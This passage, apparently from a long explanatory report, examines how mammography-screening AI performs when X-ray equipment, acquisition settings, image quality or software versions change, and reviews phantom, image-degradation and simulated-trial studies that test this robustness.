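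The researchers simulated double reading with Mia in place of the second radiologist. If Mia agreed with the first reader, that decision stood. If they disagreed, the simulation used the arbitrators' original decision or, if there had been no arbitration, the original second reader's opinion. The results were at least non-inferior to ordinary double reading for every manufacturer and site on recall rate, cancer detection rate, sensitivity, specificity and the share of recalled women who had cancer. Non-inferior means the figures ruled out a relative worsening of more than 10%.

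With this design, a bad threshold has little effect on the recall rate. When Mia flags a healthy woman whom the first reader considers normal, the simulation uses the decision humans made at the time, which was usually not to recall her. Even a program that flagged every examination would increase recalls only among women whom the first reader wanted to recall and the arbitrators had cleared. False alarms instead lead to more disagreements. Arbitration would have risen from 3.3% of examinations to 12.3%, though Sharma and colleagues estimate that radiologists would still have had 30% to 45% less work overall. Arbitrators who saw Mia's opinion might also have decided differently than the simulation assumes.

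The results for Mia on its own are more informative. Across equipment from the three manufacturers in Britain, its sensitivity ranged from 76.9% to 79.9% and its specificity from 89.2% to 89.9%. A threshold as badly wrong as the Scottish one would have produced a specificity of about 52%, so nothing comparable happened at these sites. Results differed in Hungary, where women return after two years instead of three, and Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the region rather than the equipment.

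The way the company chose the thresholds may explain the contrast with Scotland. Kheiron set them in advance, using patients outside the study, to balance sensitivity for screen-detected cancers with specificity. The article refers to more than one threshold but does not say whether each manufacturer had its own, or whether the patients used to set them came from the study hospitals. If the patients did come from those hospitals, the thresholds had already been adjusted to local conditions, as the Scottish service still needed to do.

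Public grants supported the British part of the study. Kheiron, which employed many of the researchers, provided the rest of the money, but an outside contract research organisation carried out the main statistical analysis. Each site contributed images from only one manufacturer's machines, and the results are not broken down by the version of the machines' software. The results are good evidence that Mia could work with four kinds of equipment, but they don't show whether it would have kept working after an upgrade.

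### Research models on unfamiliar images

A wrong threshold is easy to correct if the software still ranks women in roughly the right order. But early research models often ranked women poorly on images from new sources. In 2020, Xiaoqin Wang and colleagues at the University of Kentucky tested six models trained on a single public collection of scanned film mammograms. According to HealthExec, their AUCs (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 on images from that collection and from 0.44 to 0.65 on images from three others.

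In a later test of four published models on outside collections, three did poorly. The fourth, from New York University, had an AUC of 0.88 on its developers' own data, 0.90 on 826 examinations in a public collection and 0.84 on 11,440 British examinations. These were academic models, some trained on little data, so their failures don't show how today's commercial systems perform.

Much recent research uses foundation models, which developers train on a large and varied collection of images before adapting them to a particular task. *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025) compares several as the basis for cancer classifiers. The best was MammoCLIP, which was trained on mammograms, while the others were trained on everyday photographs or other kinds of medical image. Classifiers that used MammoCLIP had an average F1 score of 0.73 on the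 collection they were trained on, but F1 fell by up to 50% on other collections.

The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, so it depends on the threshold and on how common cancer is in the test images. It can fall steeply even when the model's ranking of images by suspicion hardly changes. The 50% drop therefore does not necessarily mean that MammoCLIP lost its ability to recognise cancer.

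Training on images from more hospitals seems to help. In *Mammo-FM* (2025), a model trained on data from several sources did better on unfamiliar data than a version trained on data from a single health system. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that its model ranked first in 20 of 24 tests on outside data, but a rank doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost on that data. Larger pretrained models may well lose less accuracy at new hospitals than earlier models did, but this work doesn't establish that a threshold set at one hospital would be right at the next.

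### Realigning the scores

The Scottish method of recalibration needs many examinations with known outcomes, which a clinic with a new machine does not have. Researchers at Kheiron and Imperial College London therefore developed unsupervised prediction alignment, which needs no outcomes (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023, *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*).

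The method uses two sets of scores, one from the machine on which the developers chose the threshold and one from the new machine. It ranks each set from lowest to highest and replaces each new score with the score at the same position in the old set. If 90% of women on the new machine score below 0.55, and 90% on the old machine scored below 0.25, 0.55 becomes 0.25. In the example of the 1,000 women, this would bring the number of flags back from 400 to 48 without anyone needing to know which women had cancer.

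Changing the threshold instead of the scores would produce the same flags, but aligned scores keep their old meaning. This matters if a programme uses several cut-offs or treats the score as a probability. In one comparison, the average gap between the predicted and actual frequency of cancer was 0.13 on the original machine and 0.29 on a new one. Aligning the scores reduced the gap on the new machine to 0.14.

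Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on a simple research network, not on Mia. They chose the threshold on Hologic images and applied it to images from three other manufacturers. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed on all three, and alignment largely restored it. Overall accuracy improved for only one manufacturer, as measured by Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one (0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one). The index rose from 0.295 to 0.651 for IMS Giotto images, but barely changed for Siemens (0.599 to 0.594) and GE (0.644 to 0.640), because alignment lowered one error rate and raised the other by about as much.

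The researchers also simulated an upgrade by sharpening the images from one machine. The balance changed abruptly, then recovered once the method had enough new scores. Scores from about 250 women were enough, and 500 gave nearly the best possible results.

Roschewitz and colleagues point out that many screening sites see 500 women within days, but the method has to align each machine separately. The Scottish service examined about 360 women a week on five machines, roughly 70 on each. After each upgrade, it would have needed three or four weeks to examine 250 women on one machine, and about seven weeks to examine 500. A clinic could notice the problem sooner by counting how many women the system flags. At 70 women a week, a rise from 11% to 30% means about 21 flags instead of eight.

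The method assumes that cancer is about as common among the women now being screened as among those screened before, that only the way the images are produced has changed, and that the software still ranks the women correctly. If a clinic began to invite women at higher risk, more of them should score above the threshold. Alignment would force the share flagged back to its old level, and some of the additional cancers would not be flagged. It also can't repair a poor ranking, because it never changes the order of the scores. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against applying alignment automatically when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that a person can look for other explanations.

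Other researchers have tried to correct the images instead. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Mammogram Image Classification* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) proposes using a network to redraw mammograms in the style of another collection, so that the classifier would not need new labels. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) describes a simpler approach that adjusts only the tone curve, which determines how bright each part of the image appears. The researchers tested it on density grading, not on cancer. Even a small correcting network fitted its training images too closely. Those images did not include the lowest and highest density grades, so the network did worse on the test images.

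A programme can also set its threshold to flag a fixed share of examinations. Hovda and colleagues did this by counting the 3% with the highest scores as flagged. The overall share then stays the same even if the scores change. But they calculated the 3% across ten Norwegian centres and 17 years of images, so a single centre or machine could still have had far more or far less than 3% of its examinations flagged.

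### A new version of the AI

The companies also change the AI itself, sometimes substantially. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a system that was updated twice while clinics were using it under supervision. The second update, in the fifteenth month, replaced the neural network's design, enlarged the training set and added new types of finding. Tests after the updates showed better accuracy.

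Transpara's update from version 1.7 to 2.1 also changed the design and added training images. The update raised the AUC from 0.908 to 0.928 on the 117,709 Norwegian examinations that Larsen and colleagues scored with both versions, and it raised the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 from 87.1% to 93.5%. It did not improve results for interval cancers. The new version also gave a score of 10 to slightly more examinations (10.7% against 10.1%), and to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled (31.4% against 25.2%).

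Because each woman had two scores, the researchers could follow individual cancers from one version to the next:

| Score of 10 from | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 631 | 66 |
| Only the new version | 58 | 23 |
| Only the old version | 11 | 24 |
| Neither version | 37 | 87 |
| Total | 737 | 200 |

The new version flagged 81 cancers that the old one had missed and lost 35, for a net gain of 46. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell this update from one that gained 46 cancers and lost none, although the difference could be important for the 35 women whose cancers were no longer flagged. In a programme that used Transpara as MASAI did, a cancer whose score fell from 10 to 9 would go to one radiologist instead of two.

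The cancers gained and lost also differed in grade. Among screen-detected invasive cancers of known grade, the update gained 45, of which about half were grade 1, the least aggressive, and nine were grade 3, the most aggressive. It lost ten, of which six were grade 3. The updated software therefore flagged 35 more of these cancers overall, but only three more of grade 3. The numbers are small, so the difference in grade may be due to chance, and the researchers found no obvious explanation for the changes. Both radiologists had rated three of the 11 lost screen-detected cancers as at least moderately suspicious, so the updated software gave lower scores to some cancers that were not especially subtle.

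The Norwegian results also come only from Siemens machines, so they don't show whether the same women would have gained or lost a flag on other equipment. The researchers did not check whether the new version marked the right places.

### The radiologists' exam

Britain already has a test for human readers that can also be used for software. Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the National Health Service must take part in PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). Each test has 60 examinations with known outcomes, chosen to include difficult ones, and readers can compare their answers with their colleagues'.

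In a 2023 study reported by AuntMinnie, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham compared Lunit's Insight MMG with 552 readers on two of these tests. At the company's suggested threshold, the software had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 89%, compared with 90% and 76% for the readers. At thresholds of 3.06 and 2.91, which the researchers chose to match the readers, it reached a sensitivity of 91% or a specificity of 77%. One cancer scored between these two thresholds, so the software flagged it only at the lower one.

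Researchers later ran two successive versions of Insight MMG on ten PERFORMS tests, totaling 600 examinations, and compared them with more than 1,200 readers. The older version had an AUC of 0.93 and a specificity of 87.4%, and the newer version had an AUC of 0.94 and a specificity of 88.2%. Neither AUC nor sensitivity differed significantly between the versions. The newer version's sensitivity was 88.7%, compared with 83.2% for the readers.

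A test on stored images with known outcomes can check an update in days, without waiting years for interval cancers to appear. It would probably catch a badly faulty version. But two versions with similar totals may have flagged different cancers, as the Norwegian interval cancers show. Stored images also can't show how the system will perform after a clinic upgrades its own X-ray machines.

A clinic could keep the images of cancers that the old version flagged and run the new version on them before switching, to find any that it no longer flags. In Norway, the new version no longer flagged 11 of the 642 screen-detected cancers (1.7%) that version 1.7 had scored 10. A clinic with 100 such cancers in its archive could expect to find one or two. A radiologist could examine each of them, but there would be too few to show what the missed cancers have in common.

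## How much does the score depend on the way the picture was taken?

In Scotland, a software upgrade on the X-ray machines changed how many women Mia would have recalled. Smaller differences between images arise every day, because the machines adjust their settings to each woman and clinics choose how their images should look. Researchers have studied the effect of these differences by X-raying a plastic breast repeatedly, deliberately degrading real mammograms, and comparing thousands of ordinary examinations.

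### From the X-ray tube to the screen

Inside a mammography machine, electrons hit a metal target, which gives off X-rays. The tube voltage, in kilovolts (kV), determines how much energy the electrons have. A higher voltage produces X-rays that penetrate the breast more easily, but it reduces the contrast between tissues. The metal of the target and a thin filter in front of it also affect the energy of the X-rays.

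The exposure is the tube current multiplied by the time, in milliampere-seconds (mAs), and it determines how many X-rays the tube produces. The X-rays reach the detector at random, so the number reaching any one point varies. If a point receives 10,000 on average, the number typically varies by about 100 (the square root of 10,000), or 1%. With half the exposure, the point receives 5,000 on average and the number varies by about 71, or 1.4%. This variation, called quantum noise, makes the image grainy and can hide tiny calcifications. A higher exposure reduces the noise but gives the woman more radiation.

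Before the exposure, the radiographer flattens the breast under a plastic paddle, which spreads the tissue out and holds it still. Some paddles are curved or flexible, which leaves the breast unevenly thick. According to *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, image processing then has to correct for the uneven thickness, and this correction also affects how the tissue looks.

The machine usually sets the exposure automatically, based on the thickness and composition of the breast, as *Investigating the Average Glandular Dose and Exposure Parameters in Mammography* describes for a Hologic machine. *Phantom‐based comparative analysis of contrast‐enhanced mammography systems* reports tests with plastic blocks in which a Hologic machine used 58 mAs at a thickness of 30 mm, 95 mAs at 45 mm and 264 mAs at 80 mm. A GE machine used 26 mAs at 45 mm, with a higher voltage. An exposure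 that is normal on one machine may therefore be unusual on another.

Finally, a computer turns the raw image into the one that radiologists see, by adjusting contrast, sharpening edges and reducing noise. Clinics seldom keep the raw images, so companies train nearly all mammography AI on processed ones. Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen (2025) collected images of a standard test object from 497 machines in the UK to see how much the processing varies, in *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems*. For each of the seven models of machine, centres were using between two and seven software versions and between three and ten processing settings. One centre used processing that no other centre in the survey did.

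Doses also varied among the 76 Siemens machines, with 25 using the standard level and 46 a higher one, including six at 150% of the standard. The test object doesn't look much like a breast, so the survey can't show how much women's mammograms would differ. However, Mackenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes in processing affected an AI system's results even though human readers could see no difference.

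### One plastic breast, 360 exposures

Alström and colleagues used a phantom, a plastic model that imitates a breast compressed to 36 mm, because nobody can X-ray a woman hundreds of times to compare settings. The phantom contained a spiculated mass about 16 mm across, which looked suspicious enough to justify recalling a real patient.

The researchers X-rayed the phantom on a Siemens machine at four tube voltages, six exposures and three combinations of target and filter. They took five images at each of these 72 settings and ran all 360 through Transpara 2.1. For each image they recorded the score the software gave the mass, from 1 to 100, or 0 if the software did not mark it.

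The machine's automatic settings were 27 kV and 71 mAs. At these settings, the software located the mass every time, but its scores ranged from 33 to 56 and averaged 42. At the same voltage and about half the exposure, the scores ranged from 36 to 63 and averaged 51. The researchers had expected steadier scores around the ordinary settings because the software was trained on clinical images. They could not tell whether the spread came from the software or from something in the experiment.

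Changing the settings affected the score most when the exposure was very low. These images were noisy, their scores were lower, and in some the software did not mark the mass at all. At 10 mAs, with the usual tungsten target and rhodium filter, each additional kilovolt raised the score by about 2.5 points, or about 30 points between the lowest voltage and the highest.

At 71 mAs, voltage had no clear effect on the score. The score fell by an estimated 0.23 points per kilovolt, with an interval from a fall of 0.85 to a rise of 0.39. Over the full 12 kV range, that is between a 10-point fall and a 5-point rise. The five scores at the ordinary setting spanned 23 points, so around normal conditions, repeating an exposure could change the score more than a large change in voltage did.

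### A second exposure, a different answer

Repeat variation hardly matters for a region whose scores are always far above or far below the threshold. For a region close to the threshold, it can decide whether the software marks it. Suppose a clinic marks regions that score above 60, and that the scores of every region vary as much as the phantom's did at the ordinary setting (a standard deviation of 9, with a bell-shaped distribution):

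| Average score of the region over many exposures | Chance that a single image scores above 60 |
|---|---|
| 42 | 2% |
| 51 | 16% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 69 | 84% |
| 78 | 98% |

A woman whose cancer has an average score of 51 would get a mark on about one exposure in six. If she had two views, and the score averaged 51 in both and varied independently, at least one view would have a mark 29% of the time. The same variation would give some healthy women a false positive.

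Some misses may therefore have no describable cause in the woman, the tumour or the machine. Most of the cancers the software missed in the third-reader study scored 9, and some might have scored 10 on another exposure. Researchers who compare such misses with the cancers the software found could be looking for a common feature that doesn't exist.

The phantom's figures can't be applied directly to patients. Alström and colleagues tested one mass in one phantom, with one machine and one product. With only five images, the standard deviation of 9 is itself very uncertain, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 5 to 26. The software was probably never trained on images of plastic breasts, and a real tumour that looked as suspicious to radiologists might get a higher and steadier score, partly because scores close to 100 have less room to vary.

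Repeatability is easier to test on patients when the screening doesn't use radiation. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* describes software that classifies photographs of the cervix as normal, indeterminate or precancer. The researchers compared two photographs from the same visit, and the software gave both the same result in 79% of 920 patients. In 23 patients (2.5%), it classified one photograph as normal and the other as precancer. Mammography software may do better or worse, because the camera and the lighting can change between photographs, but a table showing how often repeat images get the same or different results would be useful for any screening product.

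### Images that radiologists accept

AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025) describes a study in which Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and her colleagues degraded 80 mammograms, 40 with cancer, 20 with benign findings and 20 normal. They simulated blur, quantum noise, too much contrast, too little contrast, and correlated noise, in which neighbouring pixels vary together. Thirteen radiologists and two commercial AI systems then judged the images at three levels of quality: the original, the worst that radiologists would accept, and one that was realistic but unacceptable.

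In an earlier experiment, *How does image quality affect radiologists’ perceived ability for image interpretation*, Boita, van Engen and colleagues (2021) tested how severe the same five problems could be before radiologists found the images unacceptable. They based the problems on faults seen in new mammography machines during testing. To imitate blur and noise, they altered the raw image and then applied the manufacturer's processing, as a real machine would. Fifteen radiologists looked at 45 cases, each at six levels of degradation, and chose the worst version they would still accept.

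The radiologists typically accepted the noise from a 30% cut in dose when looking at calcifications, and from a 45% cut when looking at soft tissue. They accepted only slight changes in contrast. Boita and colleagues had told them where the lesions were, so the experiment measured their confidence rather than how many cancers they would have found.

Verboom and her colleagues measured accuracy:

| | Radiologists | System A | System B |
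|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, original images | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| AUC, acceptable images | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| AUC, unacceptable images | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Same recall decision as on the original, acceptable images | 83% | 75% | 80% |
| Same recall decision as on the original, unacceptable images | 82% | 68% | 78% |

The radiologists' AUC did not change, even on images of a quality they reject. Both systems' AUCs fell on those images, and had already fallen by 0.04 on images of acceptable quality. So when a radiographer checks that an image is good enough for a radiologist, that does not establish that it is good enough for the software.

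On these 80 mammograms, system B was still more accurate than the radiologists at every level of image quality. Its AUC on unacceptable images was 0.87, compared with the radiologists' 0.76 on the originals. System A was slightly less accurate than the radiologists on the original images and fell well below their score as the images got worse, so the same kind of damage would matter much more to a clinic that used system A.

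The recall decisions are harder to compare because radiologists sometimes change their minds about the same image, and their 17% or 18% of changed decisions presumably includes some of this inconsistency. Software normally gives the same image the same score, so its changed decisions must come from the altered image. System A changed its decisions clearly more often than the radiologists did, but only on unacceptable images (*p* = 0.001). For system B, the differences could easily be due to chance.

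The sample is also small, with 40 cancers and 40 other mammograms, so an AUC of 0.72 has a margin of error of about 0.11. The comparison between quality levels is more reliable because it uses the same mammograms at each level. The AUCs combine all five problems, so they can't show whether blur, noise or contrast did the most harm. They also don't show whether the damage caused more misses or more false positives. Verboom said that the team planned to repeat the test on a larger set of images.

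### 28,278 ordinary examinations

In *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025), William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and his colleagues examined whether radiologists and AI models made more errors as each of seven parameters changed: the machine version, tube voltage, two measures of exposure, paddle size, compression force and breast thickness. They used unaltered images from 28,278 screening examinations of 22,626 women. Of these examinations, 324 led to a cancer diagnosis within a year.

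The AI models came from the DREAM Challenge, an open competition with more than 1,100 participants. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* reported that none of its models matched American radiologists on its own. Lotter's team tested the best 11 models and an ensemble, which combines the results of several models.

When the exposure was one standard deviation higher, the ensemble's specificity was 4.5 percentage points lower, or 45 more false positives per 1,000 healthy women. If exposures followed a bell curve, about one woman in six would have an exposure at least one standard deviation above average. The radiologists' specificity showed no clear link with exposure (*p* = 0.44).

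Compression had the opposite pattern. An increase of one standard deviation in force was associated with a 1.3-point drop in the radiologists' specificity but no clear change in the software's (*p* = 0.60). Higher tube voltage was associated with slightly higher specificity and little change in sensitivity for both, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*. Across all the parameters, the differences reached 10 points for sensitivity and 5 for specificity. The sensitivity figures are less certain because they are based on only 324 cancers.

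These are associations, and exposure in particular may have had no effect of its own. Machines use more X-rays for thicker breasts. *The influence of mammogram acquisition on the mammographic density and breast cancer* reports a correlation of 0.70 between exposure and thickness, so thickness accounts for about half of the variation in exposure (0.70² = 0.49). The software may have flagged more healthy women at high exposure because of something about their breasts.

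Lotter's team adjusted for several clinical factors. The radiologists also read the same examinations without the same loss of specificity, so these women's mammograms were evidently not harder for every reader. But some kinds of thick or dense breast might be harder for the software to read and not for the radiologists. This objection applies less to the compression result, because compression force had almost no correlation with thickness (0.03 or less).

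### Control against realism

The phantom experiment is the best controlled. The breast and the mass stayed the same while the researchers changed the settings, so any difference between the groups of images must come from the settings or from chance. However, the result applies only to one plastic phantom. Computer-generated breasts and lesions would add variety, but they would need to be compared with real ones.

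Degrading real mammograms keeps much of that control, because each image serves as its own comparison, and the test includes real cancers. But the test depends on how well the simulation imitates a faulty machine. A program can add noise to an image but can't recover exactly what noise has hidden, so Verboom and her colleagues could test the effects of too little exposure, but not whether unusually high exposure causes false positives, as Lotter's results suggest.

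The phantom results don't settle that question either. Scores for the mass generally rose with exposure at first, then levelled off. If cleaner images also raised the scores of harmless tissue, more women without cancer would score above a fixed threshold, but the phantom study measured only the mass and used different software.

On Siemens machines, a service engineer sets the dose level, so two women with similar breasts can have different exposures because they went to different clinics. To separate the effect of exposure from the effect of thickness, researchers could compare how often the software flags healthy women of the same age, thickness and density on machines with the dose level set to 100%, 120% and 150%. The clinics might still differ in other ways, but most of the difference in exposure would come from the dose setting rather than from the women's breasts.

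### A measured range for each setting

A manufacturer or an independent laboratory could combine these methods on a test bench, a fixed set of phantoms, images and measurements that it uses for every system. It would aim to find a tolerance range for each setting, within which the software's results stay close enough to normal.

Records from clinics would determine which settings to test. Measuring the effect of 10 mAs has little value if no machine uses that setting on patients, but the British survey suggests that the tests should include 150% of the standard dose.

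The laboratory would next measure how much the score varies between repeated images at the same setting, because wide variation would make a small shift between two settings undetectable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points at the usual 5% level, it would need about 16 × *s*²/*d*² images at each setting, where *s* is the standard deviation of repeated scores. If the standard deviation were 9, it would need about 13 images per setting to detect a shift of 10 points and about 50 to detect a shift of 5. Five images per setting would be enough only for shifts of about 16 points or more.

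For real breasts, the laboratory could take mammograms from machines that already use a high dose and add noise to imitate lower ones. By adding several different random patterns to the same mammogram, it could also estimate repeat variation without exposing anyone to more radiation. The result might look like this invented example, with 200 cancers and 1,000 healthy women:

| Dose, compared with the standard | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | Within the limits? |
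|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 158 | 84 | No |
| 70% | 165 | 93 | No |
| 85% | 168 | 98 | Yes |
| 100% | 170 | 100 | Yes |
| 125% | 171 | 107 | Yes |
| 150% | 171 | 118 | No |

Here the laboratory decided in advance that the software could miss at most four more cancers than at the standard dose, and that the number of healthy women flagged must stay between 90 and 110. The tested doses from 85% to 125% of the standard met both limits, so they fall within the tolerance range. A clinic at 150% would need a different threshold or a lower dose. A programme that leaves some examinations unread would probably want a stricter limit on missed cancers.

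Contrast and sharpening need the same treatment, although they have no common scale. Each manufacturer has its own processing settings and keeps most of the details secret, so the laboratory would have to process the same raw images with every setting in use. It would need the manufacturers' software and an archive of raw images, which few clinics keep.

A separate range for each setting can also be misleading, because the effect of one setting on the score can depend on another. Alström and colleagues found that, with a molybdenum target and a rhodium filter, each additional kilovolt raised the score by about 3 points at the lowest exposure and lowered it by about 3 at the highest, so no single range of voltages would be right for both. The laboratory would have to test combinations of settings, and repeat the tests for new versions of the AI or of the machine's software.

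MAIBAI, a European project that runs from 2023 to 2026 and helped fund the British survey, is developing a standard way to test medical imaging AI, with breast screening as its example. EURAMET, the association of Europe's national measurement institutes, says clinics have been slow to adopt such systems partly because they lack robust validation procedures. The project plans to compare products on a large database of real mammograms, according to the University of Ljubljana's *MAIBAI*.

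A phantom could cover many of the combinations that such a database lacks. Three settings at five levels each make 125 combinations, and taking 13 images of each would require 1,625 exposures. At one exposure a minute, this would take about 27 hours on one machine for one phantom and one lesion.

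## Can artificial images test conditions that archives lack?

The plastic phantom in the exposure experiment represented one breast with one mass. To test more kinds of breast and tumour, researchers can simulate them on a computer or use software to alter real mammograms. They can make as many examples of a rare combination as they need, and they know where each lesion is because they put it there. They can also change one thing, such as the size of a tumour, and keep the rest of the image the same.

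A clinical trial of a Siemens tomosynthesis machine illustrates the shortage of real cases. It took about four years and included 21 women with extremely dense breasts, five of whom had cancer. A simulated version of the trial had 286 extremely dense breasts, 189 of them with lesions.

### Building a breast and X-raying it

The simulated version is called VICTRE (Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation). Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, created it to find out whether simulation could replace some of the evidence from patients. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works.

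A program first generates a digital model of a breast. It places fat, glandular tissue, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments at random within an outline of skin and chest wall, following settings for the breast's size and density. The model is a three-dimensional grid of cubes 0.05 mm across, each assigned to one kind of tissue. Another program then calculates how the breast deforms under the compression paddle.

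The researchers then insert lesions at the ends of the milk ducts, where cancers often start. VICTRE used a 5 mm spiculated mass, 2% denser than glandular tissue, and a cluster of five calcium specks, each less than 0.2 mm wide.

Next, a simulation follows a huge number of X-rays through the breast. At each step, random numbers and the physics of X-rays determine whether a ray continues, changes direction or stops in the tissue, which gives the image realistic quantum noise. A model of the Siemens detector converts the X-rays that reach it into pixels and adds electronic noise. For tomosynthesis, the program repeats the process from 25 angles and reconstructs the slices.

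The reader in VICTRE was a mathematical formula, not a deep learning system. It knew where a lesion might be and only had to determine whether one was there. Its AUCs were:

| Breast density | Masses, mammography | Masses, tomosynthesis | Calcifications, mammography | Calcifications, tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely fat | 0.972 | 0.996 | 0.923 | 0.999 |
| Scattered glandular tissue | 0.902 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.998 |
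| Heterogeneously dense | 0.760 | 0.876 | 0.968 | 0.998 |
| Extremely dense | 0.679 | 0.803 | 0.991 | 1.000 |

Masses were much harder to detect in dense breasts, as expected. But on ordinary mammograms, calcifications were easiest to detect in extremely dense breasts and hardest in fatty ones. This is probably because the densest breasts were also the smallest, at 3.5 cm thick under compression compared with 6 cm for the fatty ones. VICTRE matched size to density because the two go together in real women, so its results can't separate their effects. A simulation could separate them, but only if its designers varied density and thickness independently.

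### Where the simulation and the patients disagreed

In the trial with real women, tomosynthesis raised the radiologists' AUC by 0.043. In VICTRE, the simulated trial, it raised the AUC by 0.059. For masses alone, the gains were 0.065 in the real trial and 0.090 in VICTRE. These results are fairly close, and Badano and colleagues estimate that the simulation used a third of the resources that the real trial did.

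For calcifications, tomosynthesis lowered the AUC by 0.047 in the human trial but raised it by 0.027 in VICTRE. Judging from the published standard errors, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The researchers point out that virtual patients don't move, so tiny specks stay sharp, and that the two trials defined calcified lesions differently.

The AUCs themselves differed even more. For calcifications on ordinary mammograms, the radiologists scored 0.796 and the simulated reader 0.971. The AUCs for masses were much closer (0.858 and 0.830), but the researchers had adjusted the lesions beforehand until performance on mammograms was similar to published values, so this agreement is weak evidence of realism. The gain from tomosynthesis is a better test, because the researchers did not look at tomosynthesis results while developing the models.

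### From VICTRE to tests of AI

Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, used the same software to make M-SYNTH, a public set of images for testing AI. It has 300 breasts at each of four density levels, and half the breasts contain a spiculated mass. The researchers varied the radius of the mass (5, 7 or 9 mm), its density (1, 1.06 or 1.1 times that of glandular tissue) and the radiation dose (20% to 100% of the recommended level). The largest masses did not fit into the two denser types of breast, which leaves 30 combinations of breast density, mass radius and mass density. Each combination was imaged at five doses in 300 breasts, for a total of 45,000 images. A computer cluster produced them in about two weeks.

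A network trained on some of these images detected larger and denser masses more easily. In most comparisons, it did best in fatty breasts and worst in extremely dense ones.

The dose made little difference in the detailed results, even at 20% of the recommended level, although the paper's abstract describes a drop in performance at lower exposures. Three features of the experiment could have hidden an effect. M-SYNTH has no calcifications, the lesions that noise hides most easily. The researchers shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which probably averaged out much of the noise. They used only 50 test images for each combination of settings, too few to measure a small change in AUC.

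*T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to tomosynthesis, with 9,000 pairs of examinations. The simulated tumours grow, spreading more easily through soft tissue than stiff tissue, so they vary in shape more than VICTRE's single mass. Detection again improved when lesions were larger or denser and when breasts were fattier. But the networks took as input a flat image computed from the slices, not the slices themselves. The researchers also had to approximate how that image is made, because the commercial methods are secret.

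None of these experiments tested a commercial product. VICTRE and M-SYNTH also show the breast only from above. To test a product on a standard examination, researchers would also have to simulate the side view, with the same lesion in the matching place.

### Changing a real mammogram

Adding calcifications to real mammograms avoids the need to simulate a whole breast. In *Model‐based image restoration targeting higher‐dose digital mammography*, the researchers did this by multiplying each raw pixel by 1 − *cS*, where *S* describes the shape of the calcification cluster and *c* is its contrast. They put clusters into 100 mammograms and lowered the contrast from 20% to 1% in small steps, keeping each cluster in the same place. They used the images to test radiologists, but a similar series could show the contrast at which a program stops marking a cluster.

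Other researchers use generative models, which learn from existing images how to produce new ones. For a diffusion model, researchers add noise to real images and train a network to remove it. The network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new image.

Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, trained a diffusion model on healthy mammograms and used it to erase lesions by filling a box around each one with new tissue. At every generation step, the software restored the original tissue around the box so that the new patch would fit in.

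Comparing a cancer detector's scores before and after such an edit should show how much the lesion contributed to the score. Garcia and colleagues did not make this comparison because they thought it would reveal little about what a classifier had learned. They used the edited images for training instead, which raised the sensitivity of four networks by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points at a fixed specificity of 80%. This small gain doesn't show that the images would make a good test.

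Jaheen compared scores after replacing cancers with surrounding tissue, but used scans of old X-ray films. *Assessing the impact of counterfactuals for textural changes in mammogram classification* (Arora and Lee, 2024) proposes removing only the texture inside a lesion to see how a classifier's prediction changes. *Joint Holistic and Lesion Controllable Mammogram Synthesis via Gated Conditional Diffusion Model* (Li and Li, 2025) describes a model for adding lesions with controlled shape and texture.

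Models can also change the density of the whole breast in an image. *The Role of Synthetic Data and Generative AI in Breast Imaging* describes a series of models that made dense breasts look fatty in stages, which helped a classifier find cancers. This edit is riskier to use in a test because the model has to fill in any part of a tumour that dense tissue hides, and nobody can check the result against the original image.

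### Did the score change because of the lesion?

A system may fail on an artificial image just because the image is artificial. Lee, Mustafaev and Nishikawa (2023) point out in *Impact of GAN artifacts for simulating mammograms on identifying mammographically occult cancer* that some generative models leave a faint checkerboard pattern. Garcia's team shrank each mammogram to 512 by 512 pixels for editing and then enlarged it, which may have removed fine detail from the whole breast. Makino and colleagues found that networks can depend on such detail even far from any lesion.

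Researchers could measure this problem with a placebo edit, in which the same software replaces a healthy patch of the same size elsewhere in the breast. In this invented example, they edit 100 mammograms with cancer:

| Version of the mammograms | Flagged by the system |
|---|---|
| Original | 80 |
| Healthy patch replaced, cancer still there | 72 |
| Cancer replaced with healthy tissue | 20 |

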